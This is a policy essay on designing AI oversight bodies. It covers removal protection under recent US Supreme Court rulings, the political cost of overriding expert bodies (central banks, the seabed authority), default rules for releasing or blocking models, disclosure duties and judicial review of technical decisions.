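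The policy argument for protecting members from removal is that it helps them make credible commitments, which is hard for an official whom the president can dismiss at any time. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in the case of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038. Trump announced her removal in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office, which she disputes in court. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while the case continues.

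The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) divides the ruling into three parts. The president must tell a governor what the charge is and let her respond, though perhaps only in writing. Courts can review whether he had sufficient cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to her duties. The governors' protection is constitutional, because the Federal Reserve descends from two early national banks that the founding generation deliberately kept away from politics. The Court did not decide whether Trump may eventually remove Cook.

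Sotomayor voted with Roberts in this case, but in Slaughter's case she had asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Their objections are hard to dispute. If voters need a president who can dismiss merger regulators, they would seem to need one who can also dismiss the people who set interest rates. The Court based the distinction on history, which doesn't help anyone decide which new bodies deserve protection.

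Roberts's chain is also weaker than he suggests, at least for AI. Trump cannot run for president again, so voters can punish only his party. They cast one vote on thousands of decisions, and the harm from a badly judged release may come years after he has left. But protecting members from removal doesn't solve this problem by itself, because a protected member never faces voters, and if her board also publishes little, she answers to nobody. Protection is easier to defend when members have to explain their decisions in public.

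### What an American AI body could still look like

According to the Court, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, which includes writing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies. A commission that could block a model or order a recall would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its members at will. Lau and colleagues describe a proposal from business leaders in the Leadership Now Project that would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

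A body that only tests models and reports what it finds has a better chance of keeping its members protected from removal. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power. It is also unclear how much protection Congress can still give to junior officers whom a department head appoints. But if a failed test automatically kept a model off the market, a court could reasonably see the test as part of enforcing the law. An AI body would also struggle to claim the Federal Reserve's exemption, which rests on a tradition of national banking that dates to 1791. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving a technical body's findings legal force and protecting its members from removal.

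This is another reason to separate findings from decisions. A protected panel could publish test results, and an official whom the president can dismiss could decide how to respond. An official who disagreed with a result would then have to reject it openly instead of replacing the person who produced it.

Congress can also still require Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority for decisions. The Congressional Research Service thinks such rules could limit a president's influence but might also make an agency act slowly or not at all. Their effect depends on what happens when an agency cannot act. Suppose an AI board has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four present to do business. A president dismisses the two opposition members, so the other three cannot make decisions. If new models need the board's approval, none can go on sale, and developers will press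 the president to fill the seats. But if models can be sold unless the board objects, the board can no longer block them.

Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 from January, so they could reject replacements they thought unqualified. They could not reinstate the members the president had dismissed.

### The testing centre and the Super Intelligence Force

American AI policy currently runs through officials whom the president can remove. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate the government's AI work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ferguson lost his statutory protection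 against dismissal in June, when Slaughter lost her case.

The Force is a committee of senior officials rather than a technical oversight body. Its stated tasks are to keep America in the lead, protect the public's interests, and deal with companies, consumer groups and religious organisations, among others (CNN, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but told MeriTalk that nobody yet knew what authority the role carried, or whether it included safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

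CAISSI, the centre formerly called CAISI, is still responsible for testing but has no full-time director. Collin Burns held the post for four days and Chris Fall for three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now filling in. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase its funding. The centre's work is also growing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the agency that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave. For instance, a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

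The best argument for the centre's reported informal line to a White House office is that its tests of Fable barely affected what the government did. Regular contact might at least get officials to listen, as it seems to have done for the British institute.

But the British institute still publishes assessments, while the American centre stopped this summer. If officials softened a finding to suit a company, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that putting Clayton and Michael in charge turns model safety into a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Some findings have to stay secret, such as instructions for getting round a filter, but that doesn't explain why the centre publishes no assessments at all.

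Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for cause. The director tests models and cannot order companies to do anything, so the post is a fairly good candidate for the protection that the Court left open. Under that rule, Burns would have been entitled to a reason before he left. A court might strike the protection down, but the attempt would settle whether an American testing body can have members with secure posts, and it would be better to learn that before Congress builds a larger one.

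## Who can overrule the body, and at what cost?

A government that cannot dismiss the members of a technical body may still be able to override their decisions. The law can give this power to a minister, a legislature or a council of states. It can let the holder act with a signature or require a vote, perhaps by a large majority. It can also raise or lower the political risk of using the power, since a minister who must publish reasons and accept the blame has more to lose than one who can make a private phone call.

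Who can overrule the body, and how easily, matters as much as the body's own powers. If a minister can cancel an AI board's findings by email, the board has little more weight than an adviser. If cancelling them takes a two-thirds vote in parliament, the same board comes close to having the final decision.

### A price on overruling

The economist Susanne Lohmann worked out in 1992 how the cost of an override affects a body's decisions, using a central bank as her example. Governments are tempted to allow inflation for short-term growth, so many hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. But such a banker does too little to support the economy after a large shock. Lohmann proposed keeping the banker but letting the government overrule him at a fixed cost.

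Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*, set out a version of the model in formulas. The government and the bank both dislike inflation, and both want the economy's output to reach a target. Each measures its dissatisfaction as

loss = (output − target)² + τ × (inflation)²

where τ is the weight it puts on inflation. The bank has the higher τ. Unexpected inflation raises output one for one, because employers and workers have already agreed wages. After a shock, the bank sets inflation, and the government decides whether to pay the cost of choosing a different rate.

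Suppose τ is 1 for the government and 3 for the bank, and overriding the bank adds 2 to the government's loss. If it would take 8% inflation to bring output up to the target, each side's preferred rate is 8% divided by (1 + τ), which is 4% for the government and 2% for the bank. A rate that is d points from the government's choice adds 2d² to its loss, so a one-point difference adds 2, the same as an override, and a two-point difference adds 8.

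| Inflation needed to reach the output target | Government wants | Bank wants | Government's extra loss if the bank gets its way | Bank sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 4% | 2% | 1% | 2 | 1% |
| 8% | 4% | 2% | 8 | 3% |
| 12% | 6% | 3% | 18 | 5% |

In the first two rows the bank does as it likes, because the government would lose at least as much from an override as it gained. In the third, the bank knows that the government would overrule its preferred choice and impose 4%. It therefore sets 3%, which it prefers to 4% and which leaves the government with too little to gain from an override. The government gets most of what it wants without overruling the bank.

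The cost of an override determines how far the bank's rate can be from the government's choice. If an override cost 8, the bank could differ by up to two points and would set its preferred 2% in the third row. If it cost nothing, the bank would always have to set the government's rate.

A record with no overrides therefore proves little about a body's independence. The government may have agreed with the body or found the cost of overruling it too high, but the body may also have given way to avoid being overruled. Lossani and colleagues think the US Federal Reserve behaves as the model predicts, acting freely in normal times and becoming less able to resist political pressure in bad ones. They cite statistical work linking the state of the economy to political pressure, and that pressure to changes in policy. This fits the model, but a recession would also give the Federal Reserve its own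 reasons to change policy.

In *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, Mihov and Sibert (2002) object that Lohmann's model requires the government to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely, which no real government can do. The public must also believe that the government would intervene in an emergency but not at other times. Mihov and Sibert propose a committee with overlapping terms, published votes and no override. In their model, new members who would tolerate some inflation vote against it at first to gain a reputation for toughness, unless the shock is large. The result is similar to Lohmann's, so staggered terms may achieve part of what an override does, but they offer no remedy if the whole committee is wrong.

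Giving way in advance is also more harmful for some tasks than for others. An AI board that wants to hold a model back for eight weeks could reasonably settle for five if ministers wanted two, but it should not report that a filter works when it doesn't. An override that covers the board's decisions but never its test results gives the board less reason to distort those results.

### Directing the Bank of England

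The British Treasury has four legal powers to direct the Bank of England. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) compares them with the American arrangements and reports that the Treasury had never used any of them. Nobody could be quite sure about the oldest, though, because the law does not require the Treasury to tell Parliament or the public when it uses that power. Salib was a lawyer at the Bank, writing in a personal capacity.

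Since 1946, the Treasury has had the power to give the Bank of England any directions it thinks necessary "in the public interest", after consulting the governor. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, the finance minister, Alistair Darling, asked whether he could use this power to control the Bank's emergency lending. His officials told him it might be legal, but he held back because he thought a public row with the governor would be disastrous at such a time. His successor, George Osborne, later said that overruling the governor in the middle of a crisis would have added to the sense of chaos.

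The cost of an override is fixed in Lohmann's model, but for Darling it rose with the severity of the crisis. An override like this may be hardest to use when the minister most wants it, so the body may have more freedom in an emergency than lawmakers intended.

Parliament responded in 2012 by creating a narrower power with a procedure agreed beforehand. The Treasury can now direct the Bank's use of some crisis tools, such as emergency loans and the rescue of failing banks, if there is a serious threat to financial stability and public money is at risk. If no public money has been used yet, the Treasury must also wait for the Bank to notify it of the risk. This gives the Bank some control over when the Treasury can overrule it, so the law requires the Bank to send the notice immediately. Some people suspected the Bank of being slow with such warnings, partly because in 1984 the finance minister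 learned only on the morning of the crisis that a failing bank, Johnson Matthey, had put public money at risk.

The UK Parliament's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) sets a separate rule for interest rates. The Treasury may direct the Bank of England only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Its order takes effect at once but lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Even with approval, it lapses after three months. The Bank's legal duty to pursue stable prices is suspended while the order is in force, so the Bank can't be blamed for missing that goal.

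Nobody has defined "extreme". When the bill was before Parliament, members asked the minister which economic crises over a 25-year period would have qualified. She thought Britain's forced exit from the European exchange-rate system in 1992 would not have, but an event like the Gulf War might. Mihov and Sibert argue that no law can define such a trigger precisely, so an opportunistic government could claim an emergency when there wasn't one. Salib and Skinner add that courts would be slow to replace the Treasury's view with their own. In practice, the 28-day vote does more than the wording to prevent abuse.

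Salib and Skinner conclude that a narrow, public override may protect a central bank better than no override. American presidents have no legal power to overrule the Federal Reserve on interest rates, but several have pressured it informally, without having to tell Congress. A narrow power also protects ministers from demands that they use it. Under the broad 1946 power over the Bank of England, a member of Parliament once asked the Treasury to make the Bank print notes faster so that they would carry the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation.

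### Australia keeps its override

Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* lets the government overrule the Reserve Bank without an emergency, and the override has no fixed expiry date. If the Treasurer and one of the bank's boards disagree about whether a policy is best for the Australian people, they must first try to settle it. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement, and the government can then set the policy by order.

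The Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for that policy and, within 15 sitting days, put the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement before both houses. Parliament does not have to approve the order. The British rule relies mainly on a vote, while the Australian one relies on publicity and on making it clear who is to blame.

In 2023, an independent review recommended abolishing the Australian government's power to overrule the central bank, which no government had used. The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* summarises the evidence a Senate committee heard for and against the proposal. Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, argued that similar countries had no such power and that a confrontation between ministers and the central bank was unhealthy. But Britain does have such a power, and Mihov and Sibert listed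 New Zealand as another example in 2002. Without the power, Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law.

Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, wanted to keep the override. He thought the procedure was so politically demanding that governments would use it only in very rare cases, and that without it a government in a crisis would rush through a badly drafted law. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, feared that without the override ministers would privately pressure board members. The economist Steven Hamilton recalled that in the 1930s the head of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government money for its spending plans, and the government could not overrule him.

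The government kept its power to override the Reserve Bank, and the law in force since March 2025 doesn't limit that power to emergencies. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had offered such a limit, according to Johnston in *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms*. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) still called the override an emergency power in its report on the final deal with the Greens. But the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) repealed only the first subsection of the section that contains the override and left the override itself unchanged.

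For an AI body, Macfarlane and Denniss have the better argument, provided that the government must publish the body's statement alongside its own. A minister who can lawfully disagree with the body in public has less need to replace its staff or stop publishing its statements.

### When two states out of 36 are enough

Overriding a central bank depends on one government's willingness to act. Overruling the experts at the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, is much harder because many governments must agree. Companies and states submit mining plans to the specialists on the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, who make a recommendation to its Council of 36 states.

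Under a 1994 agreement on carrying out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Council can reject a plan that the commission recommends approving only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its four chambers. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically.

Three of the chambers have only four members each. One represents major consumers of the minerals, one the largest investors in seabed mining, and one the major exporters of the minerals. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth chamber.

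If all 36 states voted and there were no chambers, rejecting a plan by two-thirds would take 24 votes, so 13 states could save it. The chambers reduce that number to two. Rejection also needs a majority in each small chamber, which is three of its four votes, so if two members back the commission, the other 34 states cannot reject the plan. If two of the four are absent or abstain, one vote is enough to save it, because one against one is not a majority. Both states may come from the investors' chamber, so governments with money in seabed mining can protect a plan that almost every other state opposes.

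The commission's "no" is also hard to overturn. The Council can approve a plan against the commission's advice, but if it has to vote, approval requires a two-thirds majority and no majority against it in any chamber. Three states in a small chamber can therefore uphold a refusal. If the Council does nothing after a "no", the plan stays unapproved.

Environmental groups and some governments complain that the commission holds most of its meetings in private. As a result, the Council, which needs an exceptional majority to reject a recommendation, often has to vote without seeing the evidence behind it. The commission's defenders reply that applications contain valuable geological data, that members speak more freely in private, and that the chair publishes a summary. Protecting commercial secrets is a good reason to withhold the data, but not the commission's reasoning on environmental harm.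 If two states can make a recommendation binding on 34 others, those others need enough information to argue with it.

The European Union has used a similar rule since 2011 for fines on euro countries that break its budget rules. Finance ministers had been reluctant to punish one another's countries, and in 2003 they suspended the procedure against France and Germany. Most EU decisions need a qualified majority, usually 55% of the voting states with 65% of their combined population. Under the 2011 rule, called reverse qualified majority, a fine that the European Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority votes it down within ten days. The country facing the fine does not vote.

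Germany, France and one other country could uphold a Commission recommendation to fine Spain, because the countries opposed could not represent the 65% of the population needed to reject it. But in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had missed their targets, the Commission recommended reducing their fines to zero, and the ministers agreed. The voting rule protects a fine only if the Commission is willing to recommend one. A body whose decisions are almost impossible to overrule can still give way before it decides, as the bank does in Lohmann's model.

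### Released unless blocked, or blocked unless approved

The choice of what happens to a model when a technical body fails to act can reverse the effect of the same experts' votes.

Suppose a body has five members, needs four votes to act, and each member independently judges a model correctly 70% of the time. At least four of them will be right 53% of the time, and at least four will be wrong 3% of the time. In the remaining cases the body cannot act, and the default applies.

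| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Released unless four members vote to block | 47% | 3% |
| Blocked unless four members vote to approve | 3% | 47% |

The first rule requires a large majority to block a model, so any two members can get it released by refusing to vote for a block. The second requires a large majority to approve a model, so any two can keep it off the market. A legislature that demands a large majority because it wants a cautious body will get a less cautious one if models can be sold unless the body blocks them.

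Whether models should be blocked or released by default depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, blocking by default is better when more than one model in 11 is dangerous, and releasing by default is better when fewer are. Legislators who choose a default are therefore taking a position on acceptable risk, even if they don't intend to.

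The EU's AI Act lets developers release models by default, while Hassabis's proposed American body would start with voluntary tests and later block releases by default. Its staff could do the same work before and after that change, but developers would then need their approval to release a model.

A law also needs a default for what happens to the body's decision once it reaches a politician. After Britain left the EU, its financial regulators took over writing detailed technical standards, but Salib and Skinner explain that a standard takes effect only if the Treasury approves it. If the Treasury refuses, it must give Parliament its reasons, along with the regulator's explanation of why it wanted the standard. This default is also "blocked unless approved", but it weakens the experts because it blocks their own rule. An AI body would be strongest if models needed its approval and its refusals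 stood unless someone overruled them, and much weaker if a minister had to sign its refusals before they took effect.

### Emergency stops and tied votes

A body that finds a model helping attackers may need to act before it has heard the developer's side. The law could let it suspend the model immediately for a short, fixed period, after which the model could return to the market unless a minister or the legislature confirmed the suspension. The body would have a reason to use this power carefully, because a refusal to confirm the suspension would be a public defeat.

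Britain's reserve power over interest rates works this way, with the government in place of the experts, but its wording has two flaws. The 28 days an order can last without a vote exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or either House is away for more than four days, so an order made just before a summer break could last much longer, up to the three-month limit. The section also doesn't stop the Treasury from issuing a new order when the old one lapses. An AI law could avoid these flaws by counting every calendar day, recalling the legislature if necessary, and allowing a second stop only on new evidence.

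Time limits can also favour the developer, who could withhold documents or access until the stop expired. The EU starts its two-week clock for an alert only once the alert is complete. Similarly, the clock on a stop could pause while the developer owes the testers something they need. The length of the limit also matters. Lutnick lifted the Fable order after 18 days, so a 28-day limit would not have affected it, but a 14-day limit would have required him to renew it in public or let it lapse.

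An oversight body needs a rule for tied votes. The Reserve Bank of Australia's Monetary Policy Board has nine members, so it can tie only if someone is absent or abstains. The person in the chair, normally the governor, then has a second, casting vote. Five members are enough to hold a meeting, so if only five attend, one abstains and the others split two to two, the chair and one other member can set the country's monetary policy.

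A casting vote is convenient when a central bank has to choose some interest rate, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe. If eight members are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they split evenly in about 14% of cases. After such a split, the two answers are equally likely to be right if they were equally likely before the vote. The chair's second vote then adds no information, but it gives more power to whoever appointed the chair. Legislators could instead specify in law what happens to a model after a tie.

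## What must the body publish, and who reviews its reasons?

Ministers who publicly overrule an AI board, legislators who vote on its refusals, and voters who hold both to account need to know what the board found and why. If the board publishes only its verdicts, they can see that it blocked a model but not whether it had good grounds. However, publishing its findings and reasons can make members more guarded with one another, and evidence about AI may itself be dangerous to release.

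### What each duty lets the public check

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the United States' general law on the openness of expert committees. It also contains the balance requirement that Judge Murphy applied to the vaccine committee. The rules that the European Commission wrote for the EU's scientific panel have one article on openness, Article 12.

| What a body could publish | What the public could check | US advisory committees | EU scientific panel |
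|---|---|---|---|
| Members' interests | Whether a member stands to gain | Usually filed in confidence | Required |
| Agendas | Which dangers the body is ignoring | Required in advance | Not required |
| Evidence | Whether other specialists get the same result | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Votes by name | Each member's record over time | Not required | Not required |
| Dissents | Where the majority's case is weakest | Not required | Not required |
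| Reasons | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Required, in reports and minutes | Required for opinions, with exceptions |
| The government's reply | Whether officials had an answer | Presidential committees only | Not required |

Publishing agendas in advance lets outsiders send a committee evidence on what it will discuss. The American law also lets the public attend and submit statements, unless the head of the agency closes the meeting for a listed reason, such as trade secrets, and explains why in writing. Without votes published by name, nobody outside the body can work out how often each member is right, and so whether any member deserves extra weight.

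Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, when a presidential committee publishes recommendations, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about them or why he will do nothing. AI developers may release several new models in that time. The act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so it would not require more openness from the American testing centre, which stopped publishing its assessments this summer.

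The EU panel's rules require more disclosure of members' interests. The secretariat must publish each member's CV and declaration of interests, and members must update the declaration when their circumstances change. The secretariat must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The rules do not define strategic interests. They also do not require the secretariat to weigh secrecy against the public's interest in knowing, or to publish the non-sensitive parts of an opinion.

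EU law on environmental information is stricter. The provisions quoted in a European Court of Justice (2019) judgment on pesticides require officials to read the grounds for refusal narrowly and weigh the public interest in every case. When the information concerns emissions, officials may not use several of those grounds at all. An AI law could copy this last rule by providing that trade secrecy never justifies hiding that a model failed a safety test.

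There are two ways around the gaps in Article 12. A general EU law of 2001 lets anyone living in the EU ask the Commission for its documents, so a journalist could request every alert the panel has sent, although the Commission could refuse on grounds such as public security. The panel can hold hearings with outsiders if three members ask, the chair agrees and the secretariat organises them. The secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded, and the exception for strategic interests does not apply to hearings.

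### What publication does to the members

The best evidence on how openness changes experts' behaviour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, a group of 19 officials who discuss American interest rates, with 12 voting at any one time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon agreed to publish those of future meetings too, with a five-year delay.

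Greenspan had warned Congress that if members knew their half-formed ideas would become public, the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economic theory also predicts a benefit, because people prepare better when outsiders will judge their work. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, call the harm conformity and the benefit discipline, and used the surprise of 1993 to look for both.

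The study compared what the same 19 members said in the four years before the change and the four years after it. It counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program that groups words by topic to measure what each member talked about. It also separated the economic discussion, in which members present views they have prepared over several weeks, from the policy discussion, in which the chairman proposes a decision and the others react.

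After the change, members used 53% more numbers in the economic discussion and 45% more in the policy discussion. In the policy discussion, they also gave longer speeches and argued less, speaking 30% more words but making 16% fewer separate statements and asking 29% fewer questions.

The economy also changed in those years, and the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed some short interruptions. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans. Publication should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to build, while the economy and the editing affect everyone in the room.

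Newcomers reacted more strongly to publication than colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. In the economic discussion, they increased their use of numbers by an extra 48% of the earlier average and raised a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they cut their questions by an extra 52% and their statements by an extra 34%, covered fewer topics and were slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. Publication seems to have made them better prepared but less willing to argue.

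To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members, especially Greenspan, took up the topics each member had raised. Newcomers became more influential, so the researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. This inference is the weakest step in the study, because colleagues can take up a topic without the committee setting better interest rates. The evidence for discipline is also imprecise. When the researchers pretended the change had happened in 1990, they found a shift of up to 38% in newcomers' use of numbers, which they attribute to chance.

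Calomiris (2020), however, reports that the committee's members in Washington, the governors, cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993. The heads of the regional banks cast 72 from 1994 to 2013. Publication applied to both groups, so it cannot explain the difference by itself.

More likely, the governors settled their disagreements before the meeting. They work in the same building as the chairman, and one former governor recalled that Greenspan visited each of them in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A rule that makes only the formal meeting public can lead members to debate in private instead.

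An AI board could try to gain the discipline of publication without the conformity. Each member could write down a judgment and the reasons for it before the discussion, and the board could publish these papers with the votes. It could keep the discussion private or release it years later. At the Federal Reserve, the improvement came mainly in members' prepared remarks and the harm in their reactions to the chairman, so an AI board's chair should also speak last. But delaying release by five years did not prevent the harm, apparently because newcomers were worried about their careers beyond that period.

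### Evidence that is itself dangerous

Central bank transcripts can embarrass people and may move markets, but an AI tester's notes can contain working attack code or advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI body's examinations soon would. The body would also see every leading laboratory's models before release, making it an obvious target for spies.

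One proposal is tiered disclosure. The public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings it could use to fix the model, and only people with security clearance would see the classified details of what the model can do. The tiers would be in place before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. A small group with clearance inside the intelligence services would tell the testers about current threats, without writing the tests for them.

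A rating alone would not give the public the body's reasons. The public version could safely include which dangers the testers looked for, how many days they had, what access the developer gave them, how many members agreed, and whether models already on sale could do the same thing. It should also include the margin of error. Nguyen and colleagues complain that evaluation results often leave out their uncertainty, and they want any new body to state plainly that its early findings are provisional.

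When findings are confidential, the developer can quote only the flattering parts. Nobody outside could check Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of Fable's safeguards. It would help if the body could publish the rest of any confidential finding that a company quotes publicly, apart from anything dangerous.

Somebody outside the body and the ministry also has to see the classified details to check whether the public rating matches them. One option is legislators with access to secrets, such as the House and Senate intelligence committees that oversee US spy agencies. Britain has a parliamentary committee whose reports the prime minister can censor, but each report must state whether anything has been removed. These legislators can question officials in private and cut budgets, but they cannot tell voters what they have learned, and few of them could judge a test of a frontier model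 without technical staff who also have clearance.

An inspector could do a narrower job better. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, examines how the intelligence agencies use surveillance and publishes an annual report. An AI inspector could compare the public ratings in a sample of cases with the secret files, then publish how many ratings were fair and how many files officials had classified without good reason. The inspector would be able to see if officials had softened a finding to suit a company.

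The third option, delayed release, suits information that becomes less dangerous over time. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. An AI oversight body could do the same with a method for getting round a model's filter, and require written reasons for any extension. The method would do little harm once the developer had blocked it or weaker models could produce the same output. Instructions for making a pathogen would still be dangerous decades later, so a single release date for everything would be a mistake.

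Delaying publication also gives officials time to alter the report. The body could guard against this by publishing, on the day it finishes, a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but readers could use it years later to check that they had the original.

### Hard-look review and the end of Chevron

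Judges can cancel a badly reasoned decision, while journalists can only criticise it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains how American courts review agencies that know far more than the judges do. Under hard-look review, a court checks whether the agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence, even if the court cannot tell whether the decision was correct. The reasons must also be the ones the agency relied on when it made the decision, not better ones its lawyers thought of later.

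In the leading case, from 1983, the government had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the rule because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags instead. The justices could identify that gap without knowing how airbags work.

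The same method would work for an AI board. A judge probably could not tell whether a test for cyber risk was well designed, but she could see if the board had blocked one model without asking whether weaker ones produced the same code, or had ignored the developer's evidence about a new filter. A board that kept its evidence secret would be harder to review, although judges can examine classified material in private.

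Agencies protect themselves from such reviews by explaining everything. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes how the government took three years to change one number in an air-pollution standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction. If an AI board took that long to revise a pass mark, it would be testing new models against the dangers of old ones. A statute could set a short deadline for comments on pass marks and limit court challenges to a few weeks after publication.

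Hard-look review concerns an agency's reasoning, while a separate doctrine used to protect its reading of the law. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear law means.

For an AI board, the change would matter most where the statute is vague. Suppose Congress let a board block models that pose an "unreasonable risk". Before 2024, courts would probably have accepted the board's reasonable view of which risks the phrase covered, such as whether it included gradual harm to jobs as well as cyberattacks. Now a court would decide that itself. Courts still defer to agencies' factual findings, and Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so clearly. On questions of great importance, Caputo notes, Congress has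 to be extremely explicit, and whether a board can stop the release of the most advanced AI models might well be such a question. The safest statute would name the dangers and state that the board sets the pass marks.

A third ruling from 2024, *Jarkesy*, moved some civil penalty cases from agencies to federal courts with juries. An AI board that wanted to fine a developer might therefore have to persuade jurors, which would be awkward if its best evidence was classified.

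Caputo reads these rulings, and the one that let the president dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, as attempts to move power to institutions the public can understand. He agrees that expert government has become too hard to follow, but thinks the Court's remedy weakens expertise just as advanced AI requires more of it. He proposes instead that courts defer to an agency that has audited the AI tools it uses against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Courts would review the audit rather than the technology.

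The idea could extend to an AI board's tests. A judge could ask how many of the weaknesses planted in trial models the tests had caught, a question she can understand. Caputo also suggests that courts could use AI to search and explain large technical records. That would be risky in AI cases, because the tool might come from the company whose model is in dispute.

### Reasons as good as the experts' own

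European courts have dealt more directly with officials who reject scientific advice. The main case began with virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned this use in 1998, fearing that bacteria would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, sued.

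Pfizer lost in September 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, sets out the court's reasoning. The committee only advised, so the Council could depart from its opinion. But an institution that does so must give specific reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this standard partly by relying on material in the committee's own opinion. The Council did not have to prove that the danger was real, but it could not act on pure conjecture.

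The judges also said that the politicians should have the last word because the committee's members had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, and "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Segnana agrees that when the science is uncertain, scientists should not decide whether society accepts the risk.

This duty to answer is stronger than the one in Britain's Climate Change Act, which sets no scientific standard for a minister's reasons. It also addresses the worry that judges cannot review science. In *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, Paskalev (2012) argues that the court checked whether the Council's conclusion followed from its premises, not whether the premises were true. He thinks published reasons also commit an institution for the future, because new evidence can undermine those reasons.

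His example is a genetically modified potato. The EU's food safety agency had called it safe because resistance to certain antibiotics was very unlikely to spread from it to people, and because those antibiotics were not important in medicine. Then the World Health Organization listed them as very important. The agency replied that either reason was enough by itself, and its credibility suffered. In 2013 the court cancelled the potato's approval, though it did so because the Commission had skipped a required procedural step.

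If the Commission recalled a model that its scientific panel had judged safe, the developer could sue, and the Pfizer rule would require the Commission to give reasons at the same scientific level as the panel's. The court was lenient in practice, though. In a companion case, it let the institutions ban another antibiotic without consulting the committee on it, because they had other good scientific reports.

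The rule is a much weaker check on officials who are too permissive. If the AI Office closed an alert and left a dangerous model on sale, the developer would have no reason to complain. Member states could try to sue, but private citizens seldom have the right to, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a closed alert as a decision it can review. American law has a similar gap, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts should generally not review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. Judicial review therefore pushes a technical body towards leniency, since it can be taken to court for blocking a model but usually not for failing to block one. Requiring written approval for every frontier model would give opponents of a release a decision to challenge, but it would also let rival companies use the courts to delay one another.

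### How much discretion the EU can hand to experts

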